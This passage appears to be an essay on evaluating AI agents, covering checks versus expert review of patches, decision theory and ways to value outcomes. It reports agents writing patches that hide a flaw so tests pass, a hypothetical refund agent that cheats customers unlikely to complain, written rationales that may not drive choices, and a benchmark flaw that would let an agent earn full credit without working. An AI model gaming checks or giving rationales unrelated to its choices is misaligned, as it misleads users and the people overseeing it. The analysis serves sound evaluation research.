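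One task asks for a new function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning, then sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. If somebody later changes the function to send warnings elsewhere, the message will split in two, and the maintainer had made this a blocker. A test of what the program prints today can't detect the problem, because the user sees the same text either way.

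In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reported scores of 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra on a harder set of tasks. Cognition reports pass rates separately, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside description of the previous version. A patch that clears every blocker can still lose marks, so the share of patches that clear them all must be at least as high as the score. Opus 5.5 therefore failed a blocker in at most 54.5% of its attempts. We can't compare this with METR's gap, because the blockers include ordinary correctness tests, and the scores don't show how many patches passed those tests but failed on something else.

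Security patches allow a cleaner comparison, although it is between a weak check and a stricter one, and no expert reads the patches. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes a Northwestern University study of 112 real security bugs. Patches from the newest Claude model in the study stopped the crash about 90% of the time, but passed the tests maintainers had written for their own fixes only about 61% of the time. In one example from the programming language PHP, one patch corrects the logic, while another throws an error whenever the inputs look unusual. Both stop the crash, but the second also breaks calls PHP is supposed to handle. The researchers call a patch that hides a flaw in this way "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it leads people to think the problem is solved.

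The stricter tests also give wrong results. In one case, an agent wrote a correct fix, but the benchmark recorded a failure because a test the agent had added clashed with the maintainers' test file. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in another popular benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. Some have tests so strict that they reject working code, and others have tests that let incomplete work through. On such a benchmark, some of the disagreement between automatic checks and expert reviewers would come from flaws in the benchmark.

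### Outside software

Few researchers have made the same comparison for other kinds of work, and the available results don't show a gap like METR's. *DocOps* (2026) uses a program to check agents' work on office documents, such as whether a formula still works and whether the agent left the rest of the file unchanged. A doctoral student with experience of such work reviewed 128 of the program's verdicts and agreed with 122. The other six were three wrong passes and three wrong failures, which cancel out in the overall score.

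*WebRetriever* (2026) compares an automated evaluator with human annotators on web tasks. For one agent, the evaluator reported success rates of 12.9% and 22.5% under two sets of rules, while the humans reported 11.6% and 20.4%. In *AgentRewardBench* (2025), which covers older web agents, rule-based checks instead gave consistently lower success rates than experts did. The checks also ranked one model, Qwen2.5-VL, above GPT-4o on two benchmarks where the experts ranked GPT-4o higher.

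The contrast may exist because these reviewers answered an easier question. They decided whether the agent had completed the task, while METR's maintainers decided whether to accept the work into a project they are responsible for. An office manager who had to send the document to a client might well reject more than the doctoral student did.

Benchmark designers also use expert disagreement to repair their checks. For *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), experts scored agents' office work by hand and compared their scores with the program's, item by item. When the two differed, the designers corrected the program, clarified the scoring standard or allowed for another valid approach. This is good practice, but any agreement measured after these repairs would be weak evidence of how well an unrepaired check performs.

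*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 77 everyday tasks, such as comparing products and planning trips. It uses automatic checks to test whether the work meets the stated requirements, and compares the agent's claims with the web pages the agent cites. A language model then grades each part of the work from 1 to 5. To pass, the work needs an overall score of at least 85% and no part below 3. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, passing 54.55% of tasks. Across all 23 combinations of agent and model, 32.30% of runs passed.

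That leaves a lot of unsatisfactory work, but it doesn't show how often experts reject work that passes automatic checks, because the final grader is a model and Huang and colleagues don't report how many failing runs would have passed the automatic checks alone. They did compare the model's grades with those of two human annotators. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the model's agreement with the annotators was 0.628, close to the 0.642 between the annotators themselves. As with METR's control, the human benchmark is fairly low.

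METR suspects that similar lessons apply to benchmarks of professional deliverables, such as GDPval-AA and UpBench, but gives no figures for them. The 24.2-point figure shouldn't yet be applied to legal memos or refund decisions.

### Badly made, or not worth doing?

Most of this evidence concerns badly done work. METR's maintainers never had to decide whether an issue deserved a fix, because the projects had already fixed every one. All their reasons for rejection concern how the agent did the job. In the late-parcel case, a comparable review would check whether the agent entered the credit properly and explained it clearly, but the shop's harder decision is whether to offer a credit at all.

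Real pull requests come closer to that question, since agents sometimes propose changes that nobody wants. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, found that developers had closed 1,497 of 3,225 fixes by four coding agents without merging them, or 46.41%. They read the discussions of 306 of these to find out why:

| Reason for closing the fix | Number |
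|---|---|
| Nobody responded for a set period | 53 |
| Another change replaced it | 18 |
| The problem was low priority | 3 |
| The project's architecture had changed, or the request was only a test | 2 |
| The fix was wrong, incomplete or otherwise unsuitable | 31 |
| It failed automatic tests or broke something | 22 |
| The agent or its provider failed | 26 |
| No clear reason | 151 |

Abujadallah and colleagues group the first four rows as problems of relevance, which makes relevance the most common known reason. But a lack of response doesn't show that the work was pointless, and a replaced fix may have addressed a problem worth solving. Only the three low-priority cases clearly show that the agent should have spent its effort elsewhere. The true share of such cases could be much larger, because nearly half the sample has no known reason.

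A maintainer's acceptance doesn't prove that a change is good either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines agents' changes meant to make software faster. Only one in nine included a performance test, and those that did were no more likely to be merged. Maintainers also accept code that automatic tools flag. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), they merged 73.5% of agents' proposals to reorganise code, and many of those added new warnings from Pylint, a tool that detects likely errors and poor style.

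One task in EverydayBench does involve deciding whether to act. A user plans to buy a small cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, and rent it out for short stays, and asks for a quick check of the market. GPT-6 Sol noted that the property must be legally eligible but didn't look up the local rules. If those rules forbid short-term rentals of whole homes, buying the cabin would be a mistake however good the market research is. The agent lost marks because the task's writers had considered what the user would need to know before buying. A check against only the request as written would have missed the omission.

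## Can a decision be good when its result is bad?

Suppose the user buys the cabin near Asheville and the local rules turn out to allow short-term rentals. The purchase goes well, but the agent was still wrong not to check the rules. A good decision can likewise have a bad result, because an agent has to choose before it knows how things will go.

### Judging a decision before its result arrives

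Decision analysis took this idea furthest. According to SDG's *The Clarity Test*, Ronald Howard coined the term in 1964 and held that every decision rests on what we want, what we can do and what we know. In the formula for expected gain, these are V, the available actions and *h*. SDG also attributes to Howard a stronger principle from 1968, that people should judge a decision only by its process and the information available at the time, not by its outcome.

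*What's a Good Decision* (Walls, 2016) gives two practical reasons to want a standard that doesn't depend on results. Results can arrive late, and we usually see only those of the alternative we chose. Grading decisions by their results also makes the grades depend partly on luck. Helzner notes that an insurer that labels a routing decision "correct" whenever the claim settles quietly may be rewarding a poor decision that happened to have no bad consequences.

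In the late-parcel example, 22 of every 100 customers who get the $40 credit leave anyway. If the credit was the best bet, it was also the best bet for those 22, unless the agent could have told them apart from the other 78 beforehand.

### The doctor and the three drugs

The best-known argument for separating the best choice from the best result is a case by the philosopher Frank Jackson, adapted from one by Donald Regan. Smith (2011), in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, discusses Michael Zimmerman's version, in which a doctor, Jill, has a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. She knows that drug B will partially cure him and that he will never recover without treatment. One of drugs A and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but her evidence makes each equally likely to be the cure. In fact, the cure is A.

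| Option | What Jill's evidence indicates | Expected value | Value in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 50% complete cure (50), 50% death (−100) | −25 | 50 |
| Drug B | Partial cure (40) | 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | 50% complete cure (50), 50% death (−100) | −25 | −100 |
| No drug | Permanent illness (0) | 0 | 0 |

Drug B was clearly the better choice, even though A was in fact the cure. If *p* is the probability that A is the cure, A's expected value is 50*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which exceeds B's value of 40 only when *p* is above about 93%.

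The case is unusual because Jill knows B isn't the best option. Either A or C would do better, but she can't tell which. So "choose whatever is most likely to be best" is a bad rule, since it would have her pick between A and C at random. A benchmark with the target state "the patient received drug A" would fail every doctor who gave B and pass about half of those who guessed between A and C.

Some philosophers nonetheless hold that the facts settle what a person ought to do, whatever she believes or has evidence for. Graham tentatively defends this view, called objectivism, in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness* (2021). One argument for it is that if a bystander who knew the truth told Jill "you ought to give him A", this would sound like a correction, and it's hard to see how it could be one if her evidence had already settled that she ought to give B. Another argument, which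 the reviewer of *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes against Zimmerman, is that conscientious people gather information to find out what they ought to do, which makes most sense if there was already an answer to find.

Zimmerman objects that a conscientious person never knowingly does wrong. Jill knows that B isn't in fact the best option, so objectivism implies that she knows giving it is wrong, yet a conscientious doctor would give it. Graham replies that she accepts a minor wrong to avoid risking a much more serious one.

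I think this answer saves objectivism but removes most of its relevance to judging choices, because Graham's conscientious doctor now gives the same drug as everyone else's. *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021), a post on a philosophy blog, similarly concludes that what matters in the end is how well things go, and that choosing by the evidence is the best way to pursue that. The post also replies to the argument from advice by noting that people use "ought" relative to whatever evidence they have. Bystanders who know only a little more than Jill give advice too. A colleague who was 95% sure that C was the cure would tell her she ought to give C, which has an expected value of 42.5 on that evidence, and the patient would die.

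A reviewer who looks at an agent's decision six months later has evidence the agent lacked. Given that evidence, "It should have refused the refund" may be true without being a criticism of the agent.

An agent can't always calculate expected value. Smith describes a doctor, Harry, who is treating a tremor and has no idea how likely each outcome is. The worst possible outcome has a value of −30 if he does nothing, and −110 or −160 under the two treatments. A reliable colleague tells him that doing nothing does not maximise expected value, but doesn't give him the probabilities. Smith thinks a conscientious doctor would still do nothing, to avoid the risk that the patient loses a hand. She uses the case to show that Zimmerman's argument against objectivism would work equally well against his own view, not to argue that avoiding the worst case is the true standard of obligation. Evaluators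 should also note that an agent with no way to get the probabilities may have had good reason for a cautious choice that scores badly on expected value.

### Ignorance and misjudgment

Jill's patient ends up 10 points worse off than he could have been, and none of that is Jill's fault. Often the blame is mixed. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, give a formula that separates the parts. Regret is the value lost by the chosen action relative to the best one available. If *s* is the true situation, which the agent may not know, and V(*s*, *a*) is the value of action *a* in that situation, then

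expected regret = R + I

R = max E[V(*s*, *a*′)] − E[V(*s*, *a*)]

I = E[max V(*s*, *a*′)] − max E[V(*s*, *a*′)]

where E averages over the situations the agent thinks possible, and each maximum is over all the actions *a*′ it could take. R is the cost of misjudgment, or how much worse the chosen action is than the best bet on the same beliefs. I is the cost of ignorance, or how much more the agent could expect to gain if it learned the true situation before choosing. Okcu and colleagues call R the belief-action gap and I the expected value of perfect state information.

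Suppose a customer who complains is equally likely to be wavering or loyal. A credit has a net value to the shop of +50 if the customer is wavering and −40 if loyal. Assume for now that the shop has somehow agreed on these values.

| | Wavering (50%) | Loyal (50%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the credit | +50 | −40 | +5 |
| Give nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do whichever is better, knowing the customer | +50 | 0 | +25 |

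An agent that gives nothing has an expected regret of 25. Of this, 20 is the value of the missing information, the difference between +25 and +5. The remaining 5 comes from the agent's choice, because giving the credit had the higher expected value. An agent that gives the credit still has an expected regret of 20, even though it has misjudged nothing.

Judging the decision by its result gives a very different impression. Half the time the customer is loyal, so giving nothing turns out to be best and the agent looks wise. The other half of the time the shop loses out on 50, which makes the mistake look ten times as bad as it was.

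The two parts also call for different repairs. Better reasoning can recover the 5, but only better information can recover any of the 20.

Okcu and colleagues applied the formula to a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, as it moved through a grid of cells to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the model's beliefs about its position from its internal activity, and they inferred its values from the moves it made. Over 3,194 decisions, they compared the move the model made when forced to answer at once with the move it made after reasoning:

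| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Misjudgment (R) | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Ignorance (I) | 0.214 | 0.314 |

Expected regret fell only slightly, but misjudgment fell by over 40%. The increase in ignorance partly hid this improvement.

The experiment shows that researchers can estimate the two parts separately, but I wouldn't put much weight on their exact sizes. The model could see the whole grid, so "ignorance" here means that the probes recovered its position less clearly after it had reasoned, which may reflect the probes more than the model. The inferred values are also rough. They predicted 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, on test cases where guessing among four directions would get 25%.

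### What the agent could have found out

The agent is sometimes partly to blame for the 20 points lost to ignorance. Suppose the shop keeps an order history that correctly identifies a customer as wavering or loyal 80% of the time. If it indicates "wavering", the credit is worth 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 40 = 32. If it indicates "loyal", the credit is worth 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 40 = −22, so the agent should give nothing. Each indication comes up half the time, so an agent that uses the history can expect 16, compared with 5 for the best choice without it.

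The history is therefore worth 11, and the original regret of 25 now has three parts:

- 5 for choosing the worse bet on what the agent knew,
- 11 for not reading the history,
- 9 for what nobody could have known at the time.

This kind of calculation has long been part of decision analysis. Howard considered the ability to put an economic value on removing some or all uncertainty one of the field's important features. The calculation also shows when looking something up is a waste of effort. The agent would be right to skip the history if reading it cost more than 11, or if no possible entry would change the agent's action.

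People who defend a decision by the information they had tend to forget what they could have found out. Kepner-Tregoe's *The New Rational Manager* (2021) describes a committee that hired a star from a competitor and came to regret it. Members told each other that the choice had seemed right given what they knew, but one objected that it would not have seemed right with "the information we could have had."

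The definition of *h* supports that member's view, since it includes whatever the agent could have looked up. But judging only the choice can miss a failure to look. Suppose an agent gives a customer nothing without opening the history, which would have indicated "loyal". Giving nothing was the best bet on *h*, so the agent loses no marks for its choice, although it would have done the same with a customer marked "wavering". An evaluator should record the missing lookup as a separate fault.

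### Grading an agent on what it had seen

A benchmark can build the same distinction into its answer key. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested models on 19,663 situations taken from the middle of agents' tasks, such as finding an object in a simulated house. The model sees the goal, everything the agent has done and observed so far, and a list of possible next actions. In the simulated worlds, a program works out which actions are acceptable from that record alone. If the agent has already seen the object, an acceptable action is the first step of a shortest plan for completing the task. If it hasn't, the acceptable actions are those that reveal unseen places. So a model doesn't lose marks for choosing the wrong cupboard when it had no way to know which was right.

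Li and colleagues also asked each model factual questions about the same situation, such as whether the last action had worked. Most of the models were "System One" models, which pick from a list of options in a single pass without writing out reasoning. When the six most accurate models chose a wrong action, they had answered every factual question about the situation correctly 73–85% of the time.

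JEV, one of the fast models, made 73% of its errors after answering all the factual questions correctly. This is weaker evidence of misjudgment than it seems, partly because JEV answered them all correctly in 83% of situations. If misreading had no effect on its choices, about 83% of its errors would follow correct reading. Misreading did hurt, since JEV chose wrongly 21% of the time after reading everything correctly and 38% of the time otherwise. The questions may also have missed something that the decision depended on.

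A second experiment is more convincing because it rules this out. Li and colleagues generated 1,200 situations with a short numbered list of rules ("apply the first rule whose condition holds"), so that a few yes-or-no facts determined the right action. JEV read those facts almost perfectly from the record. It chose correctly every time when given only the facts, but just 79.1% of the time when given the full record. Adding its own earlier answers to the record raised this to 96.8%. This is a clear case of misjudgment, because JEV could read the facts and apply the rules but often failed to do both at once.

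By contrast, GPT-6.1, which reasons before it answers, chose correctly 92.8% of the time. Only 26 of its 86 errors followed a correct reading of the relevant facts.

Even an answer key of this kind can be too strict. On the customer-service tasks, the acceptable actions came from conversations that had ended successfully. When the expected next step was a tool call, typically to make a change the customer had just confirmed, GPT-6.1 wrote to the customer instead in 16.7% of cases and looked something up again in another 5.3%. The benchmark counted both as errors. Whether the repeat lookup was a mistake depends on how likely it was to reveal a problem and how bad that problem would have been if left uncorrected. It's probably a waste of time for a $5 refund but may well be worthwhile for a flight cancellation.

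### Testing whether choices respond to the odds

Unlike the methods discussed so far, a consistency test doesn't require the evaluator to know which action was best. The evaluator states a standard of choice, changes the probabilities or the stakes, and checks whether the agent's choices change as the standard requires. The standard has to be explicit because reasonable standards conflict, as Helzner (2026) explains in *Measuring AI Decision Quality*. For example, a rule that minimises the worst loss would have Harry do nothing, while a rule that maximises expected value would not.

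In the credit example, if *p* is the probability that the customer is wavering, the credit is worth 50*p* − 40(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 44%. A tester could describe customers who are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% likely to be wavering and see where the agent starts offering credits. An agent that gives all four a credit isn't using the probabilities, even if each credit looks sensible by itself.

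Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, ran a test like this on ten models. Each model could answer a question or abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one cost λ points, and abstaining earned 0. If the model's confidence is *c*, answering has an expected score of *c* − (1 − *c*)λ, so the model should answer only if

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 1, it should answer when it is at least 50% confident. With a penalty of 10, the threshold is 91%, and with a penalty of 100 it is 99%.

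The models hardly responded. On a benchmark of very hard questions, they kept answering almost everything as the penalty rose towards 100, and telling them explicitly to use their confidence made little difference. For penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's choices matched the rule only 25.6% of the time. When Wang and colleagues had a program apply the threshold to the model's stated confidence, its average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.537 to −0.087. The stated confidence therefore contained useful information that the model wasn't acting on. (It may not have been the model's real confidence, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and newer models may well do better.)

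A simple count of violations treats a near-tie like a disaster. Helzner (2026), in *AI Decision Evaluation*, contrasts a system that wavers between two almost equally good ways of handling a claim with one that ignores unlikely but very costly outcomes. Both depart from expected utility, but only the second is likely to do much harm. His remedy, set out in Helzner (2026), in *From Decision Quality to SEU Sensitivity*, is to estimate how strongly choices follow expected utility:

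probability of choosing *r* = exp(α · η_r) / Σ_j exp(α · η_j)

Here η_r is the expected utility of option *r*, on a scale where the worst consequence is 0 and the best is 1, and the sum covers all the options. The number α is the agent's sensitivity. At α = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as α grows, its probability of choosing the best option approaches 1.

If three options have expected utilities of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.20, an agent with α = 10 chooses them about 55%, 45% and 0.1% of the time. About 45% of its choices would count as errors under an accuracy score. But it almost never picks the worst option, and on average it loses less than 0.01 in expected utility compared with always choosing the best one.

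In practice, an evaluator has to infer the agent's probabilities and utilities, along with α, from its choices, so the estimate is only as good as the model behind it. Helzner also stresses that this "as-if" description does not imply that the agent calculates expected utilities or has beliefs as a person does.

### A consistent agent with bad aims

An agent can pass all of these tests and still behave badly. Suppose a refund agent counts money paid out as a loss and gives no weight to the customer's interests. A customer is owed $40, and if the agent refuses and the customer appeals, the shop will have to pay $200. The agent therefore pays when the chance of an appeal is above 20% and refuses when it is lower. If the cost of an appeal doubles to $400, it correctly lowers its threshold to 10%. Its misjudgment is zero by its own values, but it cheats the customers who are least likely to complain.

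A consistent decision can still rest on bad beliefs or desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. Helzner accepts that his own tests have this limit, since a consistent system can have the wrong probabilities or utilities. In a far worse example, from the review of Zimmerman's book, a Nazi doctor experiments on prisoners in the honest belief that their misery counts for nothing, which is unacceptable however consistent he is.

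So V can't simply be whatever the agent values. Someone other than the agent has to supply it and defend it. The same goes for beliefs, because an agent convinced that every customer is lying could refuse them all and still be consistent.

### What results are still good for

Howard's principle, as SDG reports it, is right about single decisions but too strong as advice about whom to trust. Suppose a shop thinks it equally likely that the credit keeps 78% of customers, as the agent believes, or 70%, the share who would stay without any gesture. If one customer gets the credit and leaves, the probability that the credit is useless rises from 50% to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.22), or about 58%, so the shop has learned very little.

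If the agent's 78% estimate is right, the shop should expect about 780 customers to stay after 1,000 credits, give or take 13. If only 700 stay, luck is no longer a believable explanation. The estimate may have been wrong from the start, or something may have changed, such as a competitor cutting its prices. Either way, those results are now available for the next decision, and an agent that still relies on 78% is making a mistake even if its first credit was reasonable.

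Results can also expose mistakes that a review of the process would miss. If the agent and its reviewer both believe the 78% figure, the reviewer will find nothing wrong with the reasoning, and they will learn that the figure is wrong only when customers leave.

The other reason to keep looking at results is that an agent can appear to meet a process standard without really following it. If reviewers reward careful written rationales, developers will get them, whether or not they have much to do with the agent's choice. Okcu and colleagues interrupted their model at many points in its reasoning and forced it to choose a move. In the median case, its preferred move stopped changing about halfway through. When the model also announced its choice in the text, its preference had almost always settled before the announcement, typically by more than 500 tokens (roughly, word fragments).

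The second half may still have influenced the decision. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct, the model usually switched to it, so the text does affect what the model chooses. But a reviewer can't assume that the written comparison of options produced the choice.

A better check is to change the facts, such as the order record behind a refund, and see whether the decision changes. Li and colleagues changed the stated policy in some of their situations. The models read the new policy correctly but acted on it in only 22–72% of cases, depending on the model. Asking those models what the policy was would not have revealed the problem.

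## How can a result without a price be given a value?

If V can't be whatever the agent values, someone else has to supply it, and a customer's goodwill or an hour of somebody's patience has no price to look up. Economists have several ways to estimate such values, and each fails in some cases. But an evaluator rarely needs an exact figure, because a choice between a few options usually depends only on whether the value is above or below some threshold. It therefore makes sense to find the thresholds before estimating anything.

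### What is a customer worth to the shop?

In the late-parcel example, let *v* be the number of dollars the shop gains if a customer stays rather than leaves. Assume that each gesture costs the shop its face value whether or not the customer stays, and that nothing else matters. The expected values are then:

no gesture: 0.70*v*

$10 voucher: 0.75*v* − 10

$40 credit: 0.78*v* − 40

The voucher beats doing nothing when 0.75*v* − 10 > 0.70*v*. That means 0.05*v* > 10, or *v* > 200. The credit beats the voucher when 0.78*v* − 40 > 0.75*v* − 10. That means 0.03*v* > 30, or *v* > 1,000.

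| Value of keeping a customer | Best option |
|---|---|
| Under $200 | No gesture |
| $200 to $1,000 | Voucher |
| Over $1,000 | Credit |

The verdict depends on the baseline. The credit beats doing nothing once *v* exceeds $500, so a reviewer who compared it only with doing nothing would approve it for a customer worth $600, although the voucher would have been better.

The shop no longer needs to agree on the exact value of a customer. If the owner thinks it is $300 and the accountant thinks it is $800, they should both send the voucher. If their estimates are $600 and $1,500, they will disagree about which to send. At $600 the credit is worth $12 less than the voucher, and at $1,500 it is worth $15 more. That difference is too small to justify a week of debate over one parcel, but with 100,000 late parcels a year, a $15 mistake on each would cost $1.5 million.

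The thresholds are only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate them. If the credit keeps 77% of customers instead of 78%, a customer must be worth $1,500 for it to beat the voucher. At 76%, the customer must be worth $3,000. The thresholds also depend on the costs. If only half the customers use their vouchers, a voucher costs the shop $5 on average and beats doing nothing once a customer is worth $100 or more.

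The owner may care about more than retention. If she would pay $10 just to avoid giving a customer nothing for a late parcel, the voucher is better than doing nothing, however little the customer is worth.

### Prices of similar things

One way to estimate *v* is to find the price of a close substitute. The shop can use advertising to replace this customer, whose goodwill it can't buy back. If $150 of advertising brings in a new customer who is just as good, the shop has no reason to value keeping the old one at more than $150, and it should make no gesture.

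This assumes that a new customer is a close substitute for a regular. If only one new customer in four becomes a regular, replacing a regular costs $600, and the voucher is the best option. The best option therefore depends on a judgment about how close the substitute is, even though the price of advertising is a known fact.

Prices can also be far below what a good is worth to the person who needs it. A vial of insulin may cost $35, but an agent that forgets to reorder it for a diabetic may do more than $35 of damage. The price is a fair measure of the loss only if the patient can easily get another vial in time.

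Share trading comes close to the ideal case, because the substitute is an identical share. In December 2020 the SEC, the US securities regulator, found that the broker Robinhood had sent customers' orders to trading firms that gave worse prices than other brokers' customers got. The SEC put the total loss at $34.1 million after subtracting the commissions customers had saved. Robinhood paid $65 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings.

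The SEC could calculate a loss because US markets continuously publish the best available prices for each share. Trading firms often fill small orders at slightly better prices than these, and the difference, called price improvement, gives brokers' results a common scale. In outline, the loss on an order is

(improvement elsewhere − improvement at Robinhood) × shares − commission saved

For example, if other brokers' customers got prices 2 cents a share better, a customer who ordered 1,000 shares lost $20, or $15 after subtracting the $5 saved on commission.

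TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, argues that the SEC could calculate a number only because there was a public quote to subtract from. That is mostly right, but the SEC also needed other brokers' results as a baseline. Neither exists when an agent chooses a pair of headphones for someone. Price, quality, delivery date and taste all matter, and nobody publishes a quote that combines them. As TinyFish also points out, Mastercard's rules for disputed payments cover goods that never arrive or don't match their description, but not headphones that work well and are still worse than a pair the agent never showed the buyer.

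### The cost of putting it right

If an agent enters the wrong delivery address and the shop can redirect the parcel for $12, the mistake cost about $12. The cost of a repair is often the easiest estimate to get, because someone in the company has usually made the same repair before.

The cost of a complete repair is an upper limit on the loss, since nobody has to lose more than the repair costs. The real loss may be much smaller. Recovering a deleted folder of old drafts might cost $5,000 even if nobody wants them. Many repairs aren't complete. Restoring a database brings back the records but not the sales the company lost while the database was down, and sending a customer a second email doesn't make them forget that the first was rude.

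Repair costs also leave out the value of the finished result. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to make an agent's patch mergeable, which would cost about $43 at $100 an hour. The patch is therefore worth about $43 less than a finished one. The finished patch could be worth $50 or $50,000, depending on what the fix does for the project's users.

### Values inferred from behaviour

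People reveal something about their values by what they give up. Economists estimate the value of quiet by comparing the prices of similar houses near an airport and far from one, and the value of a park from the time and money visitors spend getting there.

The shop could do the same with its own past decisions. If its human staff have always sent the $40 credit when the $10 voucher was available, they have acted as if a customer were worth more than $1,000. But their choices show what they think a customer is worth only if they knew that the credit keeps just three more customers in a hundred than the voucher.

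The method also assumes that people could have chosen otherwise. A customer who takes a $10 voucher instead of spending an hour on the phone to get more money may value the hour above the extra money, or may be at work and unable to call.

We can't use the agent's own behaviour to determine V. The refund agent cheats quiet customers, so a V inferred from its behaviour would rate the cheating as good.

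### Asking people what they would pay

Some things have no price, and people's behaviour doesn't show how much they value them. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, many Americans cared about seabirds and otters they would never see. Economists could estimate the value of that loss only by surveying people, a method they call contingent valuation.

Oil companies and environmental economists fought over whether such surveys meant anything, so NOAA, the US agency responsible for the oceans, appointed a panel led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. Its 1993 report concluded that surveys could be reliable enough to serve as a starting point for courts, but only under strict conditions. Among other things, researchers should:

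- interview a random sample of the population, preferably in person;
- ask people how they would vote on a programme with a stated cost, instead of asking them to name a sum;
- ask what people would pay to prevent a future harm, not what they would accept as compensation;
- describe accurately what the programme would achieve;
- remind people of the alternatives, and that they would have less money for other things;
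- let people decline to vote, and ask everyone for their reasons;
- show that the answers respond to the size of the benefit.

That last condition has been the hardest for surveys to meet. Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked separate groups what they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. So a bird was worth about 4 cents in the first group and less than a twentieth of a cent in the last. People seem to have been pricing the idea of helping birds rather than the number saved.

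Defenders reply that this was a poor survey. It also told people what share of the bird population was at stake, and the share was tiny in every version. Richard Carson, in *Contingent Valuation: A Practical Alternative When Prices Aren't Available* (2012), argues that well-designed surveys usually do find that people will pay more for a larger quantity. Jerry Hausman's reply in the same journal, subtitled "From Dubious to Hopeless", objects that even when answers rise with quantity, they don't rise by the right amount, and that people say they'd pay more than they do when real money is involved.

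Before multiplying the amount people say they would pay to avoid a harm, an evaluator should test whether that amount changes with the size of the harm. Suppose a company wants to know what customers would pay to avoid arguing with its support agent. It could ask one group about a ten-minute argument and another about a two-hour one. If both groups answer $15, the company has learned that people dislike arguing with support agents, but it shouldn't multiply $15 by the number of arguments to get a total.

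Questions about choices are easier to answer than questions about money. TinyFish expects the first credible attempt to value agents' purchases to involve sampling real purchases and asking the buyers what they would have picked themselves. This would show how often the agent's choice differed from the buyer's, but not how much the difference mattered. The answers could also be skewed, because buyers may grow fond of what they already own.

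### Official values for life and health

When lives are at stake, governments have often already set a value. The US Department of Transportation used $13.7 million as the value of a statistical life in its analyses for 2024. The figure is inferred from behaviour, mainly from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs. It is a price for small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death.

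Suppose a pharmacy's agent can order an extra check that costs $20 and reduces the chance of a fatal mix-up from three in a million to one in a million. The check is worth 2/1,000,000 × $13.7 million = $27.40, so the agent should order it. If the check cost $40, the agent shouldn't order it unless it also prevented lesser harms.

This reasoning doesn't apply to a person in known danger. Almost nobody thinks an agent taking a call about a heart attack should compare the cost of the ambulance with $13.7 million or anything else.

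Official values also depend on their purpose. For many years NICE, which advises England's health service on treatments, generally approved those costing less than £20,000 to £30,000 for each added year of life in full health. At £30,000 a year, 40 years of healthy life come to £1.2 million, a small fraction of the American figure. NICE was asking what a fixed health budget could afford, whereas the Department of Transportation was asking what people would pay for safety. An evaluator who borrows an official value should therefore choose one made for a similar decision. The advantage of an official value over one the evaluator makes up is that people have already debated it in public.

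### Weighted rubrics

Evaluators who are uneasy about putting dollar figures on such things often use a rubric instead. They score the work on several criteria, multiply each score by a weight and add up the results:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The ratio of two weights is the rate at which the evaluator will trade one criterion for the other, so the weights are effectively prices. If any criterion is measured in money, the weights also give every other criterion a dollar price.

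Suppose the shop's rubric gives an agent 5 points for each percentage point of expected retention and subtracts 1 point for each dollar spent. Making no gesture scores 350, the voucher 375 − 10 = 365, and the credit 390 − 40 = 350, so the voucher wins. With a retention weight of 12, the scores become 840, 890 and 896, and the credit wins. The choice changes because a weight of 5 implies that a customer is worth $500, below the $1,000 threshold, while a weight of 12 implies $1,200, above it. A committee could easily make this change after briefly discussing how much retention "matters", without noticing that it had more than doubled the value of a customer.

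Weights also mean little without the range of scores they apply to. If accuracy and tone each count for half of the total, but every agent scores between 95 and 97 on accuracy and between 20 and 90 on tone, then tone almost entirely determines how the agents rank.

A more serious problem with a weighted sum is that a high score on any criterion can make up for a low score on another. With enough points for empathy, an agent can issue a forbidden refund and still get a good score. Cognition's blockers avoid this because nothing can offset them. Even with sensible weights, the total depends on how reliably graders score each criterion.

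### What a job pays

Some benchmarks appear to avoid the valuation problem by using work that somebody has paid for. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, released in February 2025, contains 1,488 freelance programming jobs for which clients had paid $1 million in total. The payments range from $50 for a small bug fix to $32,000 for a new feature. An agent "earns" the full payment if its work passes and nothing otherwise. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned about $400,000. (Zhu and colleagues later found the flaw that would have let an agent earn everything without doing any of the work.)

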